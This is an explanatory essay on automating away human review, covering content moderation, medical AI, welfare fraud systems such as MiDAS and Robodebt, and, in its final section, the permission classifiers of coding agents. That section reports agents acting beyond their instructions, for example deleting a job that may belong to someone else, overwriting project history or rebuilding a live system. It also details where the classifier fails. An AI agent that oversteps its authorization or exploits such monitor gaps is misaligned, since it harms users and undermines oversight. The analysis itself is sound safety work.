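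YouTube's video removals nearly doubled in the second quarter of 2020, and reinstatements roughly quadrupled. Wrongful removals probably rose too, but appeals data aren't enough to tell by how much. There were about 161,000 if creators appealed every wrongful removal, and about 5.7 million if unappealed removals were wrong as often as appealed ones. The actual number is probably well below 5.7 million, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal. But creators had less reason to appeal than usual, because YouTube mostly stopped issuing strikes (penalties that can lead to a channel's removal) for videos that no person had reviewed.

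A better clue is YouTube's statement that in a normal quarter its reviewers clear millions of videos flagged by the software. If the software removed just one million videos that spring which reviewers would have cleared, the 161,000 reinstatements would have corrected about one in six of those mistakes, after the videos had been offline for a time.

In September 2020 YouTube began bringing back more human reviewers. Its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times that machines could not be as precise as humans (Tubefilter). Software was good at finding videos that might be harmful, but people were better at deciding which to remove (Search Engine Journal). YouTube reported at the time that software had first detected 95% of the videos removed that spring (Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020)), a figure that is easy to misread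 as the share that software decided to remove.

Facebook had mixed results. According to its report for the same quarter, it acted on 22.5 million pieces of hate speech, up from 9.6 million in the previous quarter. But on Instagram, which it owns, it acted on only 275,000 posts about suicide and self-injury, down from 1.3 million. Facebook said it relied heavily on people to review such posts, and that their decisions also helped its software find copies. It could not always offer appeals, so the number of appeals fell when more information about mistakes would have been useful. The digital-rights group EFF criticized Facebook's approach and argued that human moderators are indispensable because software often misunderstands context.

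The pandemic is an imperfect experiment because it also changed what people posted and watched. YouTube lowered its standard for removing videos when it lost reviewers, so nobody can fully separate the two effects. But losing the reviewers forced YouTube to choose between removing more acceptable videos and leaving up more harmful ones.

### Meta's change of January 2025

In January 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would require more confidence before removing content. It said its systems had been removing too much, and estimated that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. Its software would now search only for illegal material and severe violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation, drugs and fraud. For less severe violations, Meta would usually wait for somebody to report the post. It also ended its fact-checking programme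 in the United States.

In the next quarter, Meta reported about half as many enforcement mistakes in the United States. Violent and graphic content rose from an estimated 0.06–0.07% of Facebook views to about 0.09%, which Meta attributed partly to more people sharing such material and partly to its effort to reduce mistakes. As in the worked example, fewer wrongful removals came with somewhat more missed harm. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives a share of 0.15–0.16% for the last quarter of 2025, down from 0.19–0.20% in the quarter before. Changes in measurement can also affect these numbers.

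The Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta created to review its decisions, objected that Meta had announced the changes hastily and had published no assessment of their effects on human rights. Waiting for users to report content shifts work from the company to them. That may be reasonable for a rude comment seen by hundreds of people, but members of a closed group who enjoy abusing someone are unlikely to report each other.

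Meta also says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content people posted. That is a share of all posts, most of which were never candidates for removal. In the worked example, a platform that removes everything scoring 0.80 or more wrongly removes only 0.05% of all posts, but about 7% of its removals are mistakes. Because Meta's users produce hundreds of billions of posts and comments each quarter, 0.1% would be hundreds of millions of wrongful removals.

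### Automating Meta's product reviews

Before Meta launched a new feature or changed an algorithm, human reviewers used to assess whether the change might violate users' privacy, harm children or spread dangerous content. In May 2025 the American broadcaster NPR reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision listing the risks and what the team had to do about them. The team would then confirm that it had met the requirements.

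The change removed an approval layer inside Meta. The company said it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing them, and that people would still handle new and complex issues. But the documents showed it was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. A former executive told NPR that launching more products faster, with less scrutiny, would create higher risks.

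In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organization. According to a memo reported by Business Insider, the executive in charge told staff that automated reviews had given more accurate and reliable results, so the company needed fewer people in some roles. Managers rarely cite a system's performance so directly when cutting the people who did its work. However, the public has no data to check the executive's claim.

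The questionnaire is probably the weakest part of the arrangement, because the team that fills it in wants to launch the product. A human reviewer can ask about something the team left out, whereas software that relies on the questionnaire can assess only what the team discloses. A bad product decision can also affect billions of people, and they can't appeal it.

### TikTok's moderators

TikTok replaced moderators in several countries. It cut hundreds of jobs in Malaysia in 2024. In 2025 it planned to close a team of about 150 people in Berlin and put several hundred British jobs at risk. Software would take over some of the work, and staff elsewhere or outside contractors would do the rest. TikTok said it was concentrating the work in fewer places and using better technology. It also said automation already removed more than 85% of the content it took down for breaking its rules.

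TikTok moderators in Berlin went on strike. Britain's Communication Workers Union called the AI replacements hastily developed and immature. It also pointed out that TikTok had announced the cuts shortly before its London staff were due to vote on union recognition. Chi Onwurah, the head of a parliamentary committee, pressed TikTok for evidence that the cuts would not put users at risk.

The 85% figure doesn't settle the dispute, because it counts removals without showing how many were correct or how much harmful content stayed up. Easy cases may also make up most of that 85%. Moving work to cheaper countries would save money even if the software had not improved, so the cuts are weak evidence that TikTok had come to trust the software.

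### Language models replace reviewers in 2026

Meta (2026) made a more explicit case for automation in March 2026, announcing that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI systems once they consistently outperformed its existing methods. It would also rely less on outside moderation companies. In early tests, the systems had found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They also covered languages spoken by 98% of people online, and could take over the repetitive review of graphic material, which can distress moderators. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

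By June, language models had replaced people for about half of Meta's review requests, and the company aimed to automate at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year, according to Financial Times figures cited in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026). The article also reports that some employees warned the change was too fast and had too little oversight. Meta says its models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations.

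If those figures are right, replacing many reviewers was reasonable. In the worked example, a 13% improvement would cut the moderators' error rate from 10% to 8.7%. But an average can hide worse performance on unusual cases or a sudden fault. In late 2025, before most of the change had happened, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of posts Meta wrongly removed.

Cost was probably another reason. A week before the announcement, Reuters reported that Meta was planning layoffs that could affect at least 20% of its staff (RTÉ). Meta later cancelled a second wave of layoffs after its AI agents underdelivered (Stan, 2026, *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*), though that plan concerned staff in general rather than moderators.

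Meta has also begun to use AI to estimate how much harmful content remains on its platforms. Such estimates depend on reviewing a sample of content. For its equivalent estimate, YouTube sends a random sample of viewed videos to reviewers (Google's *Transparency Report*). If the AI that labels Meta's sample misses the same kinds of harmful posts as the AI that moderates the platforms, the estimate will be too low. To detect this, Meta would need people to label at least part of the sample independently.

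### A right to complain to a person

The EU's Digital Services Act limits how far a platform can automate appeals. Platforms must tell users when they restrict content and explain why (European Commission). All but the smallest must also let users complain free of charge, including people who reported a post that the platform then left up. Under Article 20, qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, and platforms may not decide them solely by automated means. Software can still make the first decision alone.

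The Act doesn't say how closely staff must examine each complaint, so a platform might try to comply by having an employee confirm whatever the software proposes. In the SCHUFA case, the EU's judges looked at what actually determined the outcome. They could do the same here, but Article 20 is worded differently and they have not had to decide that question.

The Act also created a public database in which platforms record their moderation decisions. A copy from September 2026 contained 3.8 billion records from 367 platforms over 180 days, and the platforms had classed 43% of the decisions as fully automated (European Commission). That percentage is a poor measure of automation on social media because most of the records come from Google Shopping and nearly all of those concern product listings, as Maynard points out. Platforms also classify their own decisions, and *Improving Regulatory Oversight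 in Online Content Moderation* (2025) reports that Facebook and Instagram had recorded no fully automated decisions, even though their own transparency reports described extensive use of them. X had a similar discrepancy.

Since the right to contest moderation decisions took effect, platforms have reversed about 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested (European Commission). In the second half of 2025, the largest platforms fully or partly reversed 39%, according to the company reports compiled in Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. People are more likely to contest a decision they believe is wrong, so these percentages are not error rates for moderation as a whole.

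Users can also take a dispute to an independent body, although its rulings don't bind the platform. In the first half of 2025, such bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 complaints in the year to March 2026 (Courthouse News). It found that platforms had wrongly removed posts and suspended accounts, and had also left up hateful content. Platforms handle far more complaints themselves, in the tens of millions.

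### When an appeal is a good enough check

Moving people from first decisions to appeals saves a lot of work. Suppose the platform in the worked example dismisses its moderators and removes every post that scores 0.50 or more. It would wrongly remove 1,880 posts a day. If 90% of the affected users notice, 20% of those appeal, and reviewers grant 80% of these appeals, about 270 posts are restored. Around 1,600 harmless posts stay down, compared with 260 under the old arrangement even before any appeals. If 5% of the users who did break the rules also appeal, staff have about 800 cases to read instead of 7,000.

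Improving only one of these steps doesn't help much. Even if every valid appeal succeeded, the platform would restore only about 340 posts. Restoring more would require more authors to learn of the decision and think it worth contesting. A notice that gives the exact reason may help with both, but some restrictions are hard to detect, such as when a platform shows a post to fewer people.

Users who appeal may not get a human review. In March 2026, Meta flagged for deletion the accounts of Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business from Portugal with nearly a million followers. A week after she appealed, a reply told her that she could not request another review. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes the rejection as automated. If no person was involved, the rejection would be hard to reconcile with Article 20 and with Meta's promise that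 people would keep a key role in such appeals. Meta answered that its older tools had banned Hanson's account and four others that the New York Times had asked about. That may mean the new models didn't make the original mistake, but it doesn't explain why the appeal failed to correct it.

More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to let humans review appeals. The European Commission had already provisionally found in October 2025 that Facebook's and Instagram's appeal systems did not seem to let users explain their case or provide evidence. Meta can contest that finding, and the maximum fine is 6% of its global revenue (RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026)).

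An appeal can also succeed too late. On 17 October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. Meta first blamed unusually high activity, then said its security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts. The suspension may therefore have been unrelated to the cuts in human review, but restoring the account could not recover the audience No Kings had missed during the suspension.

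In Brazil's presidential election the same month, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign accused Meta of restricting its posts and favouring his opponent. Meta denied treating the candidates unequally and blamed technical errors. Wallace reports that Meta told the electoral court a person would review any automatic restriction on either campaign's advertising accounts within two hours. Under that arrangement, a person reviews the restriction even if nobody notices it or complains. Meta could not afford this for every post, but it could do the same for permanent bans on accounts that people depend on for a living. Such bans are far less common than removed posts and do much more harm when they are wrong.

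## Can a removed check be put back?

YouTube could start bringing back its reviewers in September 2020 because it had sent them home only six months earlier. After years without a check, an organization may find that its people have lost the skill or left, that it has far more cases than anyone could review, and that nobody is clearly responsible for restoring the check. Researchers have tested the loss of skill in a few clinics. The evidence on the other obstacles comes mostly from governments and companies that removed people and later had to change course.

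### Do doctors get worse at working without AI?

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. The clinics were part of a trial, so they used the AI on some days and not on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the clinics introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after.

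Before the AI was introduced, the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days when it was off, they found at least one adenoma in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. If exposure to AI caused the whole drop, doctors working unaided would miss adenomas in about 60 more patients per 1,000.

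These doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they still did nearly half of their procedures without AI. If the result is right, regular unaided practice may not be enough to maintain performance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the AI become less motivated and less focused without it, which would be more a change of habit than a loss of knowledge.

The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. The doctors may have been more hurried, but the study has no data on how long they spent looking. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests seasonal variation as another possible explanation. The drop remained after adjusting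 for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was the same in both periods.

Another reason for doubt is that even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before the AI was introduced. Since AI usually helps doctors find more, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues instead suspect that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in the comparison groups had got worse. The drop in detection could also be due to chance.

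A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss in doctors' ability to detect polyps after clinics took away their AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI, and counted the patients in whom they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
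|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that performance may suffer only while doctors alternate between working with and without AI, and recover once the AI is removed. If so, a hospital could return to unaided work without a lasting loss, but performance could still drop if its AI broke down for a day. The trial was too small to settle this. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the roughly two years they took part, which could have hidden a loss.

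### When the reviewers have left

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person, while the AI continued to handle most enquiries. Customer-service jobs are fairly easy to refill because a new agent can learn the work in weeks, whereas a screening programme that had let its second readers go would have to wait years for new radiologists.

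Amazon may have tried to add human review soon after cutting staff. It laid off about 14,000 corporate employees in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026 (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). In early March, four serious incidents hit its retail website within a week. One kept customers from checking out or seeing prices for about six hours.

The Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* then described a briefing note by Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's infrastructure. According to the article, Treadwell wrote that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. Amazon denied having any such requirement, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘Proceed with caution’*. In a public statement, Amazon also said that only one of the incidents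 involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

Other internal documents suggest a broader tightening. One version of a document for the staff meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, but somebody deleted the reference beforehand. Treadwell also wrote that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the retail site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes this as a 90-day programme covering about 335 systems. Amazon's statement doesn't mention the programme. The public record is therefore better evidence of a temporary slowdown for critical systems than of a general sign-off rule.

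Amazon does confirm one new check. In December 2025, its cloud division had a smaller outage that the Financial Times blamed on Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, but said it had since introduced "mandatory peer review for production access" (access to the systems that customers use).

Checks like these need people with time to do them. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, points out that peer review requires the people Amazon has been laying off. Some engineers also linked the incidents to the job cuts, a link Amazon disputes. It is unclear how many of those laid off could have reviewed code, since Roytburg reports that the October cuts fell mostly on middle managers.

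AI also increases the amount of code to review, and NDTV reports that this had strained Amazon's usual review process. Suppose a senior engineer reviews the work of ten colleagues who each submit two changes a day, and each review takes 15 minutes. The engineer then spends five hours a day reviewing. If AI doubles the colleagues' output, the reviews take ten hours, and if the company also lays off half its senior engineers, each remaining one has 20 hours of reviews a day. The engineer must then either hold up most of the work or sign changes without reading them.

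### Michigan's fraud accusations

Michigan's unemployment agency was in financial trouble when it decided to automate. After the recession it owed the federal government $3.8 billion, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). Michigan Public's *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office* (2011) reported that the agency had missed $260 million in overpayments and fraud.

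In October 2013 the agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which could decide by itself that somebody had committed fraud. The accused could face a penalty of up to four times the disputed benefits, and the state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

MiDAS ran without human backup for 22 months, until 7 August 2015, and falsely accused about 20,000 people, Government Technology reports. When the state re-examined some of the fraud findings, 93% were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). At that error rate, a random sample of ten cases would have contained about nine mistakes, so a single employee could have found the problem within days.

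A reversal did not always mean that the claimant had been entitled to every payment. The State of Michigan (2017) reported that it found no overpayment in 5% of the reversed cases. Some of the other claimants may have owed money because of an honest mistake, but they should not have faced a fraud penalty.

The agency had little financial reason to look for errors. The cost formula counts an error that gets through as a loss, but for the agency a false accusation could bring in money. According to a December 2016 news report in the AI Incident Database, the agency's penalty fund, which came mostly from fraud fines, had grown from $3.1 million to $155 million since 2011. Legislators had just voted to use $10 million of it to balance the state budget. Officials also believed in the system, and told Michigan Public (2015) that it was saving money and rooting out fraud.

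Lawyers for unemployed people warned of a problem after they noticed a surge in appeals against fraud findings, many of which succeeded. One of them was Steve Gray, a University of Michigan law professor who ran a project that helps workers with unemployment claims. The local broadcaster FOX 17 (2016) ran a series of reports on people the system had wrongly accused. In August 2015, ahead of a critical state audit, the agency went back to having staff investigate and decide fraud cases.

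This protected new claimants but not the people MiDAS had already accused. The state could still collect from them until January 2017, when a federal judge, with both sides' agreement, ordered it to stop unless staff had reviewed and confirmed each finding. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the governor signed a law the same week requiring human verification of fraud findings. By May the state had refunded about $722,000, and in 2022 it agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit. Bridge Michigan reports that the state awarded a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS, which had cost $47 million.

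### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Australia's welfare agency, the Department of Human Services, had long compared the income that people on benefits reported with their tax records. When the two differed, a compliance officer might investigate. Officers reviewed about 20,000 such files a year, according to the Robodebt Royal Commission (overview on the legal blog barnoldlaw, 2023). Under the Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, the department largely dropped this manual work. A program compared the records and sent people requests to explain any difference. If they didn't provide enough evidence, it treated their annual income as if they had earned it evenly throughout the year.

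Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and lived on benefits for the other half. The tax office would record $26,000 for the year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. The program would then calculate $1,000 of unreported income for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, or $13,000 in total, even though every report had been correct. This error was especially likely to affect people with casual or seasonal jobs, many of whom needed benefits because their income was irregular.

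The scheme began as a budget measure to recover overpayments. Information Age reports that the government also presented it as a technological triumph, and that the department wanted to pursue as many cases in a week as it had previously handled in a year. The old method would have needed about 52 times as many officers to do that. Confidence in the technology can't be the whole explanation, because government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not comply with the law.

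Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 of them, an average of about $2,000 each. The Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

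Benefit recipients, welfare groups and journalists criticized the scheme early on. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator, notes heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. People also won cases at an administrative tribunal, which repeatedly rejected income averaging. The scheme continued anyway, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out. Each ruling settled only one person's debt. The tribunal did not publish rulings at this level, and the department did not appeal them to a higher level, where a public decision might have forced it to change the method.

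In November 2019 the Australian government announced that it would no longer raise debts based only on averaged income. Days later, it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato was unlawful. The following year it agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement, much of which was refunds and cancelled debts.

Before Robodebt, officers found out when somebody had earned the money, for example by asking employers for payslips. The scheme left that work to the recipients, some of whom had to find payslips from several years earlier. Requiring an officer's signature would not have fixed the scheme, because an officer who approved debts calculated from annual averages would have made the same mistakes as the program.

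### Who owns the decision, and who gets the blame?

Robodebt lasted so long partly because responsibility was split. One department was in charge of welfare policy and the law, while another ran the scheme. Outside bodies could examine complaints or individual debts, but none took responsibility for deciding whether the scheme should continue. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* examined failures by government lawyers and the roles of the tribunal, the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner. When an officer decides a case, a complaint can reach that officer, but under Robodebt the person who answered the phone usually hadn't made the decision and couldn't change the method behind it.

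Establishing who was at fault then took years. In September 2024 an official inquiry found that two former heads of the department had breached the public service's code of conduct. The question of corruption remained open until March 2026, when Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission published *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), its investigation of six people referred by the Royal Commission.

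Blame can also fall too quickly on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the system and its designers. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The recommendation to reprimand a Patriot officer whose crews had done what the Army trained them to do fits the same pattern.

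This kind of blame makes it harder to restore a check. If an organization concludes that one person made a mistake, it can discipline or retrain that person without asking whether the job was possible. Quinn accuses Amazon of something similar for calling the December outage "user error" while pressing engineers to use AI tools. By Quinn's account, Kiro had deleted and rebuilt part of a live system.

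Amazon's case fits Elish's description only partly. An engineer who gives a tool broad access, or follows its advice, has more control than someone watching a system that acts in seconds. Amazon also admitted that in the March incident its own systems had let one team's error do more damage than it should have. After both outages, it changed its safeguards or internal guidance, which it would have had less reason to do if it had blamed only the engineers.

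In Michigan and Australia, often no operator was close enough to the decision to be blamed for it. The accused had to prove that the program was wrong.

### What made reversal possible

In the two government cases, a few interventions by people with power over the whole process achieved more than thousands of individual complaints. A federal court order protected everyone MiDAS had accused, while a successful appeal protected only the claimant who filed it. After the Patriot shootdowns, the Air Force could restore human authorization at once because it had authority over when the Army's Patriot units could fire.

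Michigan also had what it needed to resume the work. Staff had taken part in about 28,000 other fraud findings that the state later reviewed, so the agency probably still had people who knew how to investigate a case. It also had files on past cases, so it could identify the people it had wronged and reconsider each finding, which would be impossible for an organization that keeps only a program's final answers.

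The new Michigan law makes it harder for a future administration to quietly remove the check to save money, but it can't guarantee that the check works. The findings with some human involvement also had a significant error rate, though it was lower than for the fully automated findings.

After Robodebt, the government accepted all 56 of the Royal Commission's recommendations fully or in principle, according to Services Australia, the department's successor. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that one recommendation was to let independent experts examine the algorithms behind automated decisions. Outside experts who saw the averaging rule in 2015 could have spotted the flaw without reviewing any files.

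An organization with too few reviewers for its cases can restore a check by handling fewer cases or by checking only those where mistakes do the most harm. A slowdown for 335 critical systems requires much less work from senior engineers than signing off on every AI-assisted change. Australia's welfare department could have stopped sending out debt notices that it had no officers to check, even though it could not have investigated 20,000 files a week by hand.

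## How are companies and AI laboratories handing decisions to agents now?

In early 2026, while Amazon was slowing changes to its most important systems, many users of AI coding agents were giving up their power to approve the agents' actions. The best-documented case is the permission prompt in Anthropic's Claude Code. Claude Code's first users normally approved every action themselves. Since August 2026, new users on several plans have had to change a setting to get those prompts.

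### From a yes for every action to a yes in advance

The prompts required users to approve each action unless users clicked "don't ask again", wrote a rule that allowed a whole type of command, or turned the prompts off for a session.

Users auto-approved agents' actions more often as they gained experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the agent's work from a user's message until the agent stops.

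Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving actions to watching the agent and stepping in. That is plausible, but users don't always interrupt because they caught a mistake. In 32% of interruptions the user was supplying a correction or missing technical context, in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. People who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it before their 750th session, which would raise the auto-approval rate among those who stayed even if nobody had changed their mind.

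Agents are also harder to monitor when they work for longer. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the length of the longest one in a thousand turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. In the flight-simulator experiments, people monitoring a consistently reliable routine were already missing many of its failures after about 20 minutes.

Claude Code also stops for user input, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were for approval or confirmation. These stops are useful, but the agent selects which decisions the user gets to make.

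According to Anthropic, by mid-2026 users were approving 97% of permission prompts, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. About half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

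The product still formally required approval for each action, but many users had approved commands in advance, without knowing what they would be. Thousands of users, rather than any manager, had removed this approval layer, each in their own settings, and most had not replaced it.

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode, which uses an AI classifier, the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Large companies could at first choose whether to adopt it. Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers for the extra computation, which removed one reason to run without any check. In October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps on the same plans.

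### What the automated check decides

Auto mode checks only some actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read and search files freely. It can also edit files within the project, because the user can review and undo those edits later. Most other actions go to the classifier, including shell commands and anything that affects files outside the project. The classifier's quick first stage errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage re-examines whatever the first flagged.

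The default rules cover four kinds of action:

- destroying data irreversibly or sending it outside the organization
- weakening security, for example by turning off logging or changing the agent's own permissions
- relying on code, credentials or services that the user never said to trust
- skipping a required review, or changing systems that other people share

The classifier also has to judge what the user authorized. Its rules treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode would block this because the job could have belonged to somebody else.

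The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive one can't affect the result. This is an advantage over people who read the agent's reasons first, like the analysts in Herdagdelen and colleagues' experiment.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission. If no user is present, the program stops. For some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, the user can't give permission in auto mode and must switch modes or run the command personally.

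Only blocked actions trigger the return rule. An agent that keeps trying forbidden actions will soon bring the user back, but one dangerous action that the classifier misses will not.

In Anthropic's tests of an early version, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for the company's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone dangerously beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is about 9% to 30%. The 52 cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so they exclude any that nobody noticed.

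In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic later gave the classifier more information about the systems it was protecting, which lowered the miss rate from 12% to 7% on a different set of artificial test cases.

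Most blocks are probably false alarms. If ten of every 10,000 actions are dangerous, a classifier with the early version's error rates would stop about eight of them, along with about 40 harmless ones. After a false alarm, the agent usually only has to try again, so being wrong five times out of six matters less here than it would for an alarm that people had to answer, which they would soon ignore.

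False alarms also make it hard to tell from the number of blocks how well the check works. Anthropic cites the payroll company Gusto, which had a block in about 10% of its sessions, as evidence that auto mode is useful. But if the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session of 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one block.

### Is it safer than the prompts it replaced?

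The classifier blocked far more of the planted commands than Anthropic's 1,053 paid testers did. The evidence from real use is harder to interpret. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions from May and June 2026 and 2.4% of the flagged auto-mode sessions. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting records from a live database.

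These are shares of flagged sessions, and the safety systems may have flagged the two modes at different rates. Suppose users ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and 63 in each contained serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally safe. Anthropic did not report how often it flagged each kind of session. The data also came only from accounts that had agreed to share them.

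In each harmful manual session, the user had presumably either approved the action at a prompt or allowed it in advance through a rule, although they had never asked for it.

Users who had turned off all checks clearly gain from auto mode. If a quarter of sessions have no check, and people catch 60% of dangerous actions in the rest, about the same share as in Ting Yan's experiment, then people would catch 45% overall. The early classifier caught 83%, though of a different set of actions.

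But the new default helped least where it could have helped most, among users who always bypassed the checks. Anyone who had set their own default kept it, so these users could carry on as before, although some people with their own default saw a single message inviting them to switch. New users who might have read every prompt carefully now started without prompts. Anthropic accepts that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for these careful users, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

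The case for auto mode therefore depends on what it replaces. Gusto had a good reason to adopt it, because tiresome prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. A bank whose engineers read each command has less reason to switch.

### OpenAI's equivalent

OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit certain files and run local commands but can't reach the internet. Users previously approved each action that went beyond the sandbox. With Auto-review, a second AI agent does so.

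*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of automated review with 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720.

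| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Reading, searching and editing project files | Anything the sandbox allows |
| Ordinary actions blocked | 0.4% of all actions | About 1% of reviewed actions, or 0.07% of all actions |
| Overreaching actions missed in tests | 17% of 52 real cases (early version) | 9.7% of artificial cases |
| After repeated refusals | Returns to asking the user | Stops the run |

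The miss rates come from different tests, so they can't show which product is safer. The approval rates are more informative. OpenAI's reviewer approves about 99% of requests and still catches about nine in ten overreaching actions. The 97% approval rate that made Anthropic suspect its users of clicking without reading therefore doesn't prove that they were careless.

The sandbox's limits cover 93% of the actions in this example without a separate judgment on each one, much as a trading limit applies to every order. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation explains that turning on Auto-review replaces only the reviewer and leaves those limits unchanged. The user still decides which files the agent may edit and whether it can use the network, and these settings now matter more than any single approval.

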